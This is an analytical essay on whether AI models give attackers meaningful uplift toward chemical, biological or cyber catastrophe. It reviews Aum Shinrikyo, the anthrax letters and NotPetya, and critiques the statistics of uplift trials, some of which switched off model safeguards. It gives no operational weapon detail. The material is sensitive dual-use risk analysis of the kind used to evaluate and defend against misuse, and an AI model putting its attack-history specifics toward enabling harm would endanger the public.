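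The argument's premises are easier to test than its conclusion. The case would weaken if models stopped improving on relevant tasks, if beginners with unrestricted models repeatedly failed to outperform a control group, or if open-weight models matched today's best proprietary ones for years without any rise in serious attempts at catastrophic misuse. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends setting concrete triggers of this kind, tied to observable indicators, for revising assumptions about AI.

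Casper and his co-authors answer the charge with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may occur. These are better than a general warning, but most can be checked only after an attack has happened. They therefore test whether the authors understand the threat better than they test whether the authors are right about its urgency.

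Detailed scenarios are also limited as evidence because they show only that an attack is possible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) acknowledges that they can become more specific than the evidence allows, and calls for separate evidence on what starts a failure, how it spreads, what limits it and whether people could recover.

### Who gains from the warnings

Developers have an interest in this debate. When a developer warns that its model is dangerously capable, it also advertises the model. Large companies can meet costly rules more easily than small ones, and warnings about open-weight models favour companies that sell access to proprietary ones. Both 2023 papers had authors who worked at leading AI companies, and one of the papers suggested licensing.

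A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false, and developers also have a strong interest in playing down the danger. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that delays a release for further testing risks losing customers to less cautious rivals. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents large AI developers, conceded in *The AI Security Landscape* that cyber risks are "easy to sensationalize and overstate", but insisted that the threat is real. People who don't sell models, including the Cambridge researchers and the Five Eyes agencies, have also given warnings. They have some interest in the matter too, since public concern about a threat helps those who study it or defend against it.

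The more serious problem is that developers hold most of the evidence. They know how their models performed in internal tests and what their users attempted, and they choose what to publish. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether a developer's warning or reassurance is honest or self-serving. Anderljung and colleagues wanted outside experts to examine models before and after release, which would help outsiders judge both kinds of claim.

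### Present harms and blocked research

AI already causes harm through scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent. Critics object that concern about a possible catastrophe takes money and attention from these victims. Anderljung and colleagues replied that current harms need urgent action and that regulation of the most advanced models should complement that action.

That is a statement of intent, and budgets are limited. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report is a mild example of the problem. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the previous edition had covered, to concentrate on risks from the most advanced models. The report notes that a United Nations panel deals with the broader issues.

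The calculation can include this cost. If spending $200 million on fraud prevention would save $400 million a year, then safeguards against catastrophe must save at least as much to justify the same spending, and the break-even probability in the example rises from 0.25% to 0.5%. The conflict is smaller for cybercrime and fraud, where the same account monitoring and software updates help against both everyday and catastrophic attacks, than for biology, where measures against a rare attack do little for today's victims.

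Restrictions can also block legitimate research, a cost that doesn't appear in a developer's accounts. Bengio and colleagues note that some abilities that could help make a biological weapon are also useful in medical research, and that broad restrictions on cyber capabilities could slow defenders and weaken security. If refusals to legitimate scientists cost society $2 billion a year in delayed work, the total cost in the example rises to $2.2 billion and the break-even probability to 2.75%, eleven times the original figure. Vetted access for scientists would reduce this cost.

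The objection that refusals hinder honest scientists is hard to reconcile with the claim that the information is available anyway. Refusals would hinder them greatly only if the model gave them help they could not readily get elsewhere, such as through a search engine, and some of that help would probably be useful to an attacker too. The same answer may still help a vaccine laboratory more than an attacker, because the laboratory already has equipment and training that most attackers lack.

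## What past attacks show

Without any help from AI, attackers have killed people with nerve gas and anthrax and have cost companies billions of dollars. Their successes and failures give some idea of which obstacles a model would have to remove. There are very few past cases involving mass-casualty weapons. Costly cyberattacks are more common, and at least one did damage far above the $1 billion threshold that three American states use to define catastrophic harm.

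### A cult with money and scientists

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, ran the most extensive non-state biological weapons programme yet discovered. The cult grew out of a yoga studio in 1980s Tokyo. By 1995, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, it had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in three other countries. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, had long predicted an apocalypse. After the cult spent millions of dollars on Japan's 1990 parliamentary election and won hardly any votes, he set out to cause one.

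The cult was also willing to spend millions on weapons. The head of its biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had begun doctoral work in virology. Another senior member was a medical doctor. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the attacks, while ordinary members staffed the production sites, probably often without knowing what the sites were for.

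Aum Shinrikyo's biological work failed. In 1990 and 1993, members released large quantities of material that they hoped would kill, but as far as anyone knows it harmed no one, including members who accidentally breathed it in. Asahara, the group's leader, concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

The chemical programme did produce a working weapon. On March 20, 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground. The attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

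### Was skill the bottleneck?

The usual explanation for the difference is tacit knowledge. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led a study of the cult based on interviews and correspondence with its former leaders, published as *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011). At its launch, he said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The cult's lead biologist had studied viruses and had little practical experience with bacteria.

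The two programmes had the same leader and the same source of money, so neither a lack of funds nor a lack of will can easily explain why only one worked. If Danzig is right, written information matters more in chemistry than in biology, and the tacit-knowledge argument is less reassuring about chemical weapons than about biological ones.

But the biological programme had so many faults that it is hard to blame any one of them. Bleek thinks that the cult's bungling mattered as much as the difficulty of the task. The cult probably failed at the first stage, obtaining a dangerous organism, and would probably have failed at later ones too. It also expanded its work without evidence that the earlier steps had succeeded, a lapse of judgement that an adviser with no laboratory experience could have pointed out. An AI model might therefore have helped Aum with some of its problems even if it could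 not teach anyone to handle bacteria. A later section covers laboratory trials, which can test how much practical skill people gain from a model.

The 2001 anthrax letters are the main counterexample to the idea that an attacker needs a large organisation. Someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, killing five people and sickening 17. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010 and found that Bruce Ivins had acted alone. *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (Harvard National Security Journal, 2010) reports that Ivins was a long-time anthrax researcher at a US Army institute and that investigators traced the spores to a batch he had made and kept. He had died in 2008, so no court tested the evidence. The National Academy of Sciences later found that the science alone could not prove where the spores came from. The government's published reply is listed in the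 Justice Department's *Amerithrax Documents*.

If the official account is correct, one person with the right job did what a cult with 10,000 members could not. This weakens the case that organisation is necessary but fits the claim about tacit knowledge very well, since Ivins had spent much of his career acquiring it. Attacks by people like him were rare because few people had his skill and hardly any of them wanted to kill. A model that gave outsiders even part of his skill would enlarge the group from which such an attacker might come. The death toll is a poor guide to the harm he could have done, because he sent the letters to only a handful of addresses.

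### How much two cases can support

According to Bleek, the cult's programme and the anthrax letters are the only two known non-state efforts to make and release biological weapons as an aerosol, or to make and release anthrax in any form. The bibliography *CBRN Annotated Bib* describes a disagreement over the cult's record. Those who play down the threat point to the cult's difficulties despite its resources, while others treat Tokyo as proof that terrorists can use such weapons. Biosecurity experts were still citing Aum in discussions of AI in September 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. In the same article, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman said that scientists had not reached a consensus on how much risk AI poses in biology.

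Two attempts that fell short of mass casualties are weak evidence of how likely a third would be to succeed. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, both would still fall short a quarter of the time. A common statistical standard is to reject a success rate only if it would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time. By that standard, two failures rule out only success rates above about 78%.

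The years without a catastrophe are slightly more informative. No non-state attacker has killed thousands of people with a biological weapon in the 31 years since the Tokyo attack. If the risk was constant over that period, this record rules out an annual probability above roughly 9%. It would take about 1,200 such years to rule out 0.25%, the break-even figure in the earlier example about the cost of safeguards. People who worry about AI also don't expect the risk to stay constant.

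The list of attempts may also be incomplete. Neighbours complained about a smell from one of the cult's buildings and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the sarin attack. If the cult had broken up in 1994, its biological programme might never have been discovered. If other groups have failed unnoticed, attempts succeed less often than the known cases suggest, but more people want to make them than those cases suggest.

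According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several senior public figures and political scientists once predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon within five or ten years. They were wrong. Like those who warn of attacks today, they expected a few determined people to acquire the means, although they had no reason to expect machines that could give expert advice. Their mistake should lower confidence in any warning that comes with a date, but it has less bearing on whether AI would make an attack easier.

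### The most expensive cyberattacks

Cyberattacks have a much longer record of success. The costliest so far is NotPetya, which Russian military intelligence released against Ukraine on June 27, 2017. It looked like ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, but the attackers had no way to unlock the data and meant only to paralyse victims' systems. It got in through tax software that Ukraine required businesses to use, then spread worldwide through the Ukrainian subsidiaries of multinationals.

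Estimates of NotPetya's damage grew as people counted more of the losses. At the end of 2017, the security firm Cybereason put the total at $1.2 billion based on company disclosures, according to CFR's *Malware Attacks Impact Operations and Bottom Line*. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) identified eight listed companies that NotPetya hit directly, including the shipping line Maersk ($300 million), FedEx ($400 million) and the drug maker Merck ($670 million). Together, the eight lost about $1.8 billion.

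The three economists then compared the change in profitability at those companies' customers with the change at similar firms that had no such supplier. They attributed the difference, 1.3 percentage points, to the attack and estimated the resulting loss at $7.3 billion, four times the direct losses. They called this estimate conservative. It depends on the two groups being alike in every other way that affected profits, and it leaves out Ukrainian firms, hospitals, governments and unlisted companies. The usual figure for the whole attack is $10 billion, which also appears in Liberty Street Economics' *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021).

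WannaCry, a ransomware attack in May 2017, spread in much the same way through older Microsoft systems that their owners had not updated. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. Loss estimates from the first days ranged from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion, so it is uncertain whether losses reached $1 billion.

In the 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), Britain's largest carmaker, the intruders broke into only one company. JLR shut down its computer systems at the end of August and made no cars for five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a non-profit funded by the insurance industry, estimated the cost to the UK at £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations.

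The Centre had no confirmed figures from the company, so it used public data on finances, sales and suppliers, according to Plant Services' *Cyberattack monitoring group estimates Jaguar hack cost UK $2.5 billion*. It assumed that JLR was losing about £108 million a week during the stoppage and would recover fully by early January 2026, according to BusinessCloud. Five weeks at that rate is £540 million, so most of the estimate comes from the slow restart and losses elsewhere, mainly at suppliers. The estimate may be somewhat high, because output returned to normal by mid-November, as Eastern Eye's *Jaguar Land Rover production plunges 43 per cent following devastating cyber attack* reports.

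JLR put the direct cost of the attack at nearly £260 million, according to Evo's *Jaguar Land Rover losses continue post cyber attack*. Its yearly profit before tax and exceptional items fell by far more, from £2.5 billion to £14 million. But LBC's *Jaguar Land Rover sales continue recovery after cyber attack* also mentions American tariffs, a difficult Chinese market and the end of older Jaguar models, so attributing the whole fall to the attack would overstate the damage.

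### How one intrusion becomes a billion-dollar loss

Most intrusions cost far less than this. Losses were larger in these cases because of software that many organisations shared, code that spread by itself, and halted production.

When organizations use the same software, one attack can reach many of them. Self-spreading code removes the need to break into each network separately, so the damage no longer depends on how many skilled people the attacker employs. For the hardest part of NotPetya, its developers used a tool that the US National Security Agency had built and a hacking group had leaked two months earlier. Microsoft had already published a fix, but many firms delay updates for fear of breaking other software.

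The losses are so large because production stops. A company that cannot ship goods or take orders loses revenue every day, and so do customers who cannot buy elsewhere. Crosignani and colleagues found that, among customers, NotPetya mainly hurt those with few alternative suppliers. The harm from the JLR attack spread mostly to suppliers, who had lost their buyer. Banks limited the damage from NotPetya by lending to affected firms, which they could do because the malware had not hit the banks themselves.

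A shared product is not enough on its own to make an attack catastrophic. In October 2026, attackers tampered with refrigeration systems at French supermarkets, apparently through controllers from a single manufacturer. The head of the Intermarché chain put the industry's losses at tens of millions of euros in a day, according to Mathur's *From supermarkets to airports*. A lot of food spoiled, but shops could throw it away and restock.

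For AI, this means where intrusions happen matters more than how many there are. A model that helped criminals break into ten times as many small businesses might add less to the risk of a billion-dollar loss than one that helped them find a single flaw in widely used software.

### A scenario for a systemic attack

To estimate losses beyond anything that has happened, insurers rely on models. Lloyd’s (2023), the London insurance market, worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies on a scenario in which a cyberattack on a major payments system disrupts business around the world. The model measures lost economic output over five years and has three levels of severity:

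| Severity | Probability | Five-year loss |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 3.32% | $2.2 trillion |
| Severe | 0.50% | About $9.6 trillion (implied by the other figures) |
| Extreme | 0.12% | $16 trillion |

The headline figure of $3.5 trillion is the average of the three losses, weighted by probability, if an attack takes place. Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results gives an expected loss of $140 billion.

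Lloyd's describes the probabilities as chances over the next five years, but it also calls the mildest case a one-in-30-year event, which has about a 3.3% chance of happening in a single year and about a 16% chance in five. If the percentages are actually yearly, the expected loss over five years is nearer $700 billion.

A more basic weakness is that no attack of this kind has ever happened. Even the mildest version of the scenario costs 220 times as much as NotPetya, and the estimate depends on how long payments stay down and how well businesses cope without them. Lloyd's also has a commercial interest, since its market collects more than a fifth of the world's cyber insurance premiums. The scenario is more useful for identifying the kind of target that could produce such a loss than for judging how likely one is.

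### The events against the thresholds

The next table compares these attacks with two thresholds. The lower one comes from the American state laws (more than 50 people or $1 billion in property) and the higher one from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars). It compares only the size of the harm, since none of these attackers is known to have used an AI model.

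| Event | Attacker | Casualties | Published loss | Lower bar | Higher bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum's biological releases, 1990 and 1993 | Cult | None known | None | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Tokyo sarin attack, 1995 | Cult | 13 dead, more than 5,500 injured | No figure | Almost certainly crossed | Not crossed |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | One insider, on the official account | 5 dead, 17 ill | Clean-up may have passed $1 billion | Not crossed by casualties; possibly by money | Not crossed |
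| WannaCry, 2017 | North Korea, according to the US and UK | None counted | Hundreds of millions to $4 billion | Uncertain | Not crossed |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Russian military intelligence | None counted | About $10 billion | Crossed, unless only property counts | Not crossed |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Suspected Russian hackers | None | About $2.5 billion | Crossed only if lost output counts | Not crossed |

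The Tokyo attack killed 13 people and injured 5,500, some only slightly. It crossed the lower bar if at least 38 of the injured, fewer than one in 100, were seriously hurt. Reaching even 2,000 dead or gravely injured would have required more than a third of the injured to be in grave condition, which is implausible when 13 people died.

The money column is less certain than it looks, because the state laws count damage to property and most of these losses were lost business. Two of NotPetya's victims reported repairs separately. The food company Mondelez spent $84 million of its $180 million loss on restoring its systems, and the software company Nuance spent $24 million of its $92 million loss, for a combined share of about 40%. At that rate, all eight listed companies would have spent around $720 million on repairs, which is below the laws' threshold, though Ukrainian victims would add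 to the total. Cryptocurrency thefts are a clearer case, since stolen coins are lost property. North Korean hackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025.

It is harder to say whether a non-state attacker has caused a billion-dollar loss by hacking. A loose group of cybercriminals claimed the Jaguar Land Rover attack, but investigators now suspect Russian hackers, according to The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026). *Russian Hackers Accused of Destructive Attack on Jaguar Land Rover* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that some experts see signs of Kremlin backing in the timing, the new ransomware and the efforts to hide who was responsible. iPress.ua, a Ukrainian news site citing The New York Times, reports that British police were still trying to establish whether the Russian state took part in the attack or knew about it. If the hackers acted without state support, criminals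 can already cause damage on this scale.

No non-state attacker has met the higher bar with a chemical, biological or cyber weapon. The hijackers of September 11, 2001, met it by other means, killing almost 3,000 people. Past cyberattacks have fallen far short of the bar for economic harm. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that all malicious cyber activity against the United States in 2016 cost between $57 billion and $109 billion, and a single attack would have to do more damage than that whole year of activity to meet the bar.

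AI's contribution is therefore hard to measure at both bars, but for different reasons. There are no past cases to compare with at the higher one. Attackers sometimes reach the lower one without a model, so AI's contribution would appear as an increase in how often they succeed, which would take a long time to detect. If billion-dollar cyberattacks normally happened once every four years on average and AI doubled the rate, we would expect five in the next decade, but there would be about an 11% chance of five or more even if the rate had not changed.

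## Experiments on how much AI helps people

Researchers can't use past attacks to compare people who had AI with people who didn't, so they run experiments called uplift trials, using a design from medicine. They recruit people who resemble the attackers in some threat model, usually beginners, and randomly assign them to two groups. One group can use AI models and the internet, while the control group can use only the internet. People who choose to use AI may be keener or more skilled than those who don't, and random assignment tends to divide such people evenly between the groups.

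Both groups then work on a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. They might write a plan that nobody will carry out, or make a harmless virus by methods that also work for dangerous ones. Assessors measure the results without knowing which participants had AI. In some trials, researchers also switch off the models' safeguards, because a refusal would hide what a model can do.

The result is a difference or a ratio between the groups, with a confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. A ratio of 2 means people with AI succeeded twice as often, and a ratio of 1 means AI made no difference. If the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.7, the trial found uplift. If it runs from 0.9 to 1.1, any uplift is small. An interval from 0.3 to 3 supports neither conclusion, although people often report such a result as proof that AI doesn't help.

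### The first trials

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes one of the earliest trials, which the research institute RAND published in January 2024. Twelve teams of three played attackers planning to use a biological weapon. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two unnamed AI models from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person to write a plan, and experts in biology and security scored each plan's feasibility on a nine-point scale.

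Plans written with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average than plans written without it. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. None of the plans was good enough to be the basis for an effective attack. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models of the time.

That conclusion was stronger than data from only 12 teams could support. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better, so a useful improvement was still possible. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also objected to RAND's claim that language models did not increase the risk of a biological attack, because the study had tested only the writing of plans.

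Differences between the teams seem to have mattered more than AI. RAND added three teams with unusual backgrounds, all with access to an AI model. Two teams, whose members knew little about biology or AI, scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, whose members had a lot of experience with AI models, scored 5.24, the highest of any team. But this team got its biological knowledge mainly from carefully reading academic papers, and its plan did not go through a stage of judging that had lowered the other scores. One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, so the study partly measured the effect of safeguards.

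OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on five research tasks, which covered the stages from choosing a biological agent to releasing it. Each person had up to five hours for the five tasks. On a ten-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for experts with access to GPT-4 than for those without it, and 0.25 points higher for students. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the study was too small to detect anything but a very large effect.

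The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, but the students did not, so refusals may partly explain why AI appeared to help the experts more. Answers written with GPT-4 were also longer and more detailed. As OpenAI noted, people who search the web don't write down everything they find, so the more complete answers may partly reflect better note-taking.

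### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which beginners did the laboratory work themselves. The researchers call it the largest and longest trial of this kind. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. They could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions.

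The five tasks followed the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but with harmless materials. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure a quantity of RNA. The main outcome was whether a participant succeeded at all three central tasks, which were keeping the cells alive, assembling the DNA and producing the virus.

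Staff gave participants goals and safety training but no instructions. Participants had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous exchanges. The control group's devices blocked AI. Four of the group's 76 members later admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

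Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before the trial began, so they could not choose one afterwards to suit the results. Their funders included the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry group, which had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the trial's design.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

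The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. In the cell task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference in this task was significant (79.7% against 62.5%). However, the researchers did not adjust for testing several tasks, which makes it more likely that one of them will appear significant by chance.

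The AI group also made more partial progress. The researchers divided four of the tasks into a total of 22 steps. At 21 of these steps, a larger share of the AI group had reached that point. AI seems to have helped people start the tasks and keep going, but not to have helped many more of them finish within eight weeks.

### Why the result is neither a yes nor a no

The success rate on the core sequence with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The interval is wide because there were only nine successes, and one or two more in either group would have changed the ratio a lot.

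The researchers had expected many more successes, at rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculated that about 75 people per group would give the trial 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it existed. At the control group's actual success rate, the power to detect a doubling of the odds was only about 36%.

If AI had really doubled the odds of success, the expected number of successes in the AI group would have been about ten. With five successes in the control group, the AI group needed about 13 for a statistically significant result, so the trial would usually have missed the effect. By the formula the researchers used to plan the trial, detecting a doubling of a 6.6% success rate with 90% power would take about 350 people per group, more than four times the size of the trial's groups.

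Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial and which allows for differences in task difficulty and people's ability. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end is the same as in the earlier interval by coincidence.) If 10% of beginners would succeed at such a task without AI, the best estimate is that 14% would succeed with it, but any figure from 7% to 26% is plausible.

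The statistical model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at least a little. This falls short of the usual scientific standard, and the analysis was not part of the original plan, so the trial has not shown uplift. It hasn't ruled uplift out either, because the interval includes a doubling of the success rate. The trial does make a fivefold or tenfold increase unlikely for beginners doing a typical task with the models of mid-2025. In its own commentary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site expresses "some confidence there was not a large effect", which is fair as long as "large" means much more than double.

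Modest effects on individual tasks could in principle compound. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.9. The trial showed no sign of this, since the same statistical model estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the whole core sequence, with a similarly wide interval.

The usual significance test is also a poor rule for deciding whether a model is safe. In medicine, the test puts the burden of proof on the drug company, and a drug without demonstrated benefit stays off the market. When a developer applies the same test to uplift, the burden falls on those who suspect danger, and a small, noisy trial makes the model look safer. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that relying only on statistical significance was a problem. For safety, it is more useful to look at the upper end of the confidence interval,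 which is the largest uplift that still fits the data. A developer that wants to show its model adds little needs a trial large enough to lower that upper limit.

### Smaller laboratory studies

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises two years of work on more than 30 AI systems. According to Transformer, the institute found that novices with a language model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that models were much more helpful than PhD-level experts at working out why an experiment had failed. It also found that models could cut the time needed to design plasmids, small loops of DNA that genetic engineers use, from weeks to days.

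Five people in the control group of Hong and colleagues completed the core sequence without AI, so the finding that novices "can succeed" with AI does not show that AI made the difference. The finding about failed experiments is more troubling because it concerns tacit knowledge, but the user still has to describe the problem accurately and act on the advice. Hong and colleagues count the institute's laboratory work among earlier studies that were small, short or both.

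*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory altered bacteria to make a marker molecule, some with an AI reasoning model and some with only the internet.

### Larger gains on paper and on screen

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found much more uplift than the laboratory trials did. Their 57 novices answered difficult questions about viruses and laboratory methods, or wrote code for biological problems, and spent up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a little more than threefold. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Its interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87, well above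 the value of 1 that would mean no effect.

The design was somewhat weaker than in the Massachusetts trial. Ten people without a science background did the multiple-choice and written questions, alternating between working with and without AI instead of following a random order. This controls for differences in ability, but ten people are a small sample of the public. The other 47 had scientific training and could program, and each typically did one coding task, either with or without AI.

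Novices with AI beat experts without AI on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison. On a test of practical virology, for example, novices with AI scored 27.7%, against 22.2% for the experts and 5.1% for novices with only the internet. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't show that AI gave novices an expert's overall ability in virology. The models also often scored higher alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices sometimes made the answers worse.

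AI did not help novices on one set of tasks, which involved designing a virus experiment. Those with AI scored 53.4%, and those without it scored 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave every participant the scientific paper the tasks were based on. If so, much of AI's advantage comes from finding the right source. This explanation is uncertain because errors in the instructions and refusals by some models also affected these tasks.

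Anthropic ran its own trials in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier studies and lists an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025. It also lists an Anthropic laboratory study with eight participants, which found no evidence of uplift. Zhang and colleagues say the planning results contributed to stricter safeguards for Opus 4, but they criticise earlier uplift studies for using as few as eight to ten people. With samples that small, the difference between the two Claude models could easily be due to chance, and the laboratory study could have missed even a large effect.

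Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, ran a much larger planning trial. They recruited 527 people without expert knowledge to write attack plans in all four categories of CBRN weapon, some with an unnamed pre-release model and some with a search engine. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which ones involved the model. The trial measured how much the model helped people write a plan from scratch and how much it helped them improve a plan they had written the day before without AI.

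| Type of weapon | Plans with AI that specialists rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon, plans with AI | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | No |

The table shows that expert-level instructions do not necessarily provide uplift. The specialists rated 69% of the chemical plans as expert-level, but the model was not materially more helpful than a search engine. The estimated chances of delivery are only opinions, because nobody tried to carry out a plan.

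Amazon counted uplift as material only if the model improved at least one score by a tenth of the scale or more, the difference was statistically significant, and both held for new plans as well as revised ones. In chemistry, the model improved the operational side of revised plans, such as avoiding detection, but not the science, so it did not qualify. These strict criteria make a false alarm unlikely but real uplift easier to miss, so the negative results are weaker evidence than the size of the trial suggests. Amazon added safeguards against the radiological problem before a wider release and tested the model again.

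### Why plans improve more than laboratory work

The studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues differed most in what participants had to do. Different models probably don't explain the contrast between computer work and laboratory work, since both studies used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, along with others.

On a written task, participants can copy a model's answer. Zhang and colleagues found that the AI group's answers resembled a model's writing, with more lists and explicit steps, and that people who deferred to the models tended to score higher. Laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, because a person has to turn the model's text into hand movements and judgements by eye. Both groups in the Massachusetts trial named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard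 to describe.

Mistakes also matter more in a laboratory, because one wrong ingredient usually ruins an experiment but may not stop a written plan from getting a good mark. In the DNA task, the models often gave participants incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than the control group, but their requests were no more likely to be right. An expert might have noticed the errors, but the beginners did not know enough to doubt the advice or ask a better question.

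Many participants also made limited use of the models. Four in ten never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of the cells might have helped a model identify the problem. Participants who used AI more did no better in the cell task than those who used it less. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

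Part of the gap may come from how researchers measure success. Written tests give marks for partial answers, so a small improvement shows up in the average. The main outcome in the laboratory trial was all or nothing, so people who got further without finishing counted as failures. The step-by-step results suggest the real gap is smaller than the headline figures, though they can't show whether people who got further would eventually have finished.

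Studies by RAND in 2024 and Amazon in 2026 found no overall improvement in plans for biological attacks written with AI help. The largest gains came on questions with a definite right answer. An attack plan depends on many judgements, and even specialists disagree about how good a plan is, so any improvement is harder to detect. The results fit the view that AI helps most with finding or producing correct information, and less as more of the work depends on judgement and practice.

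This gap may not last, because models that interpret images better could correct a beginner's technique, and people are becoming more used to working with AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

### Computer security

In computer security, test tasks are much closer to real ones. Researchers can copy a real network, isolate it and let participants attack it, and succeeding requires the same actions as a real attack. They can also record exactly how far each participant got.

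*Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) uses a controlled experiment to test whether AI helps people repair security flaws. The participants are freelance programmers who are not security specialists, and each works both with and without AI. Comparing each person's results across the two conditions reduces the number of participants needed, so a target of 60 was enough to detect a medium-sized effect.

A study of defenders can't measure how much AI helps attackers, because a defender has to fix the flaw without breaking the program, while an attacker only has to find one way in. A model may be much better at one task than the other. Measuring how much AI helps people is also less useful when a model can carry out most of an attack by itself. If a beginner only types in the target's name, the result depends on the model's abilities, so testing the model alone may be more informative.

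### What the trials leave out

The Massachusetts trial offered participants 156 hours of laboratory time and did not let them study the subject at home, whereas a determined attacker could spend years on the work. More time would not necessarily increase uplift, since people without AI would also learn, and some of AI's advantage might be speed. But speed matters to an attacker who might run out of money, give up or get caught.

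The trial also left out several stages of a real attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they did not have to hide anything or join the separate tasks into a single process. The trial therefore overstates AI's effect on the whole attack if AI helps little with these missing stages, but understates it if AI helps a great deal with buying equipment or avoiding suspicion. Amazon's study included these stages, but only on paper.

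Trials with fixed tasks also do not measure how much a model could help an attacker choose a method. Every participant in these trials had to attempt the task the researchers set, whereas a real attacker could ask a model which approach best suited their skills and budget, and avoid the hardest steps.

An average can also hide a large benefit to a few people. Suppose that AI made success certain for one beginner in 50 and helped no one else. A group of 77 would contain one or two such people, and a trial of that size could not distinguish their success from luck. In a large population, however, they would be the main source of danger. Hong and colleagues looked for groups that benefited more than others in the cell task and found none, but there were too few successes in the harder tasks to check for such groups.

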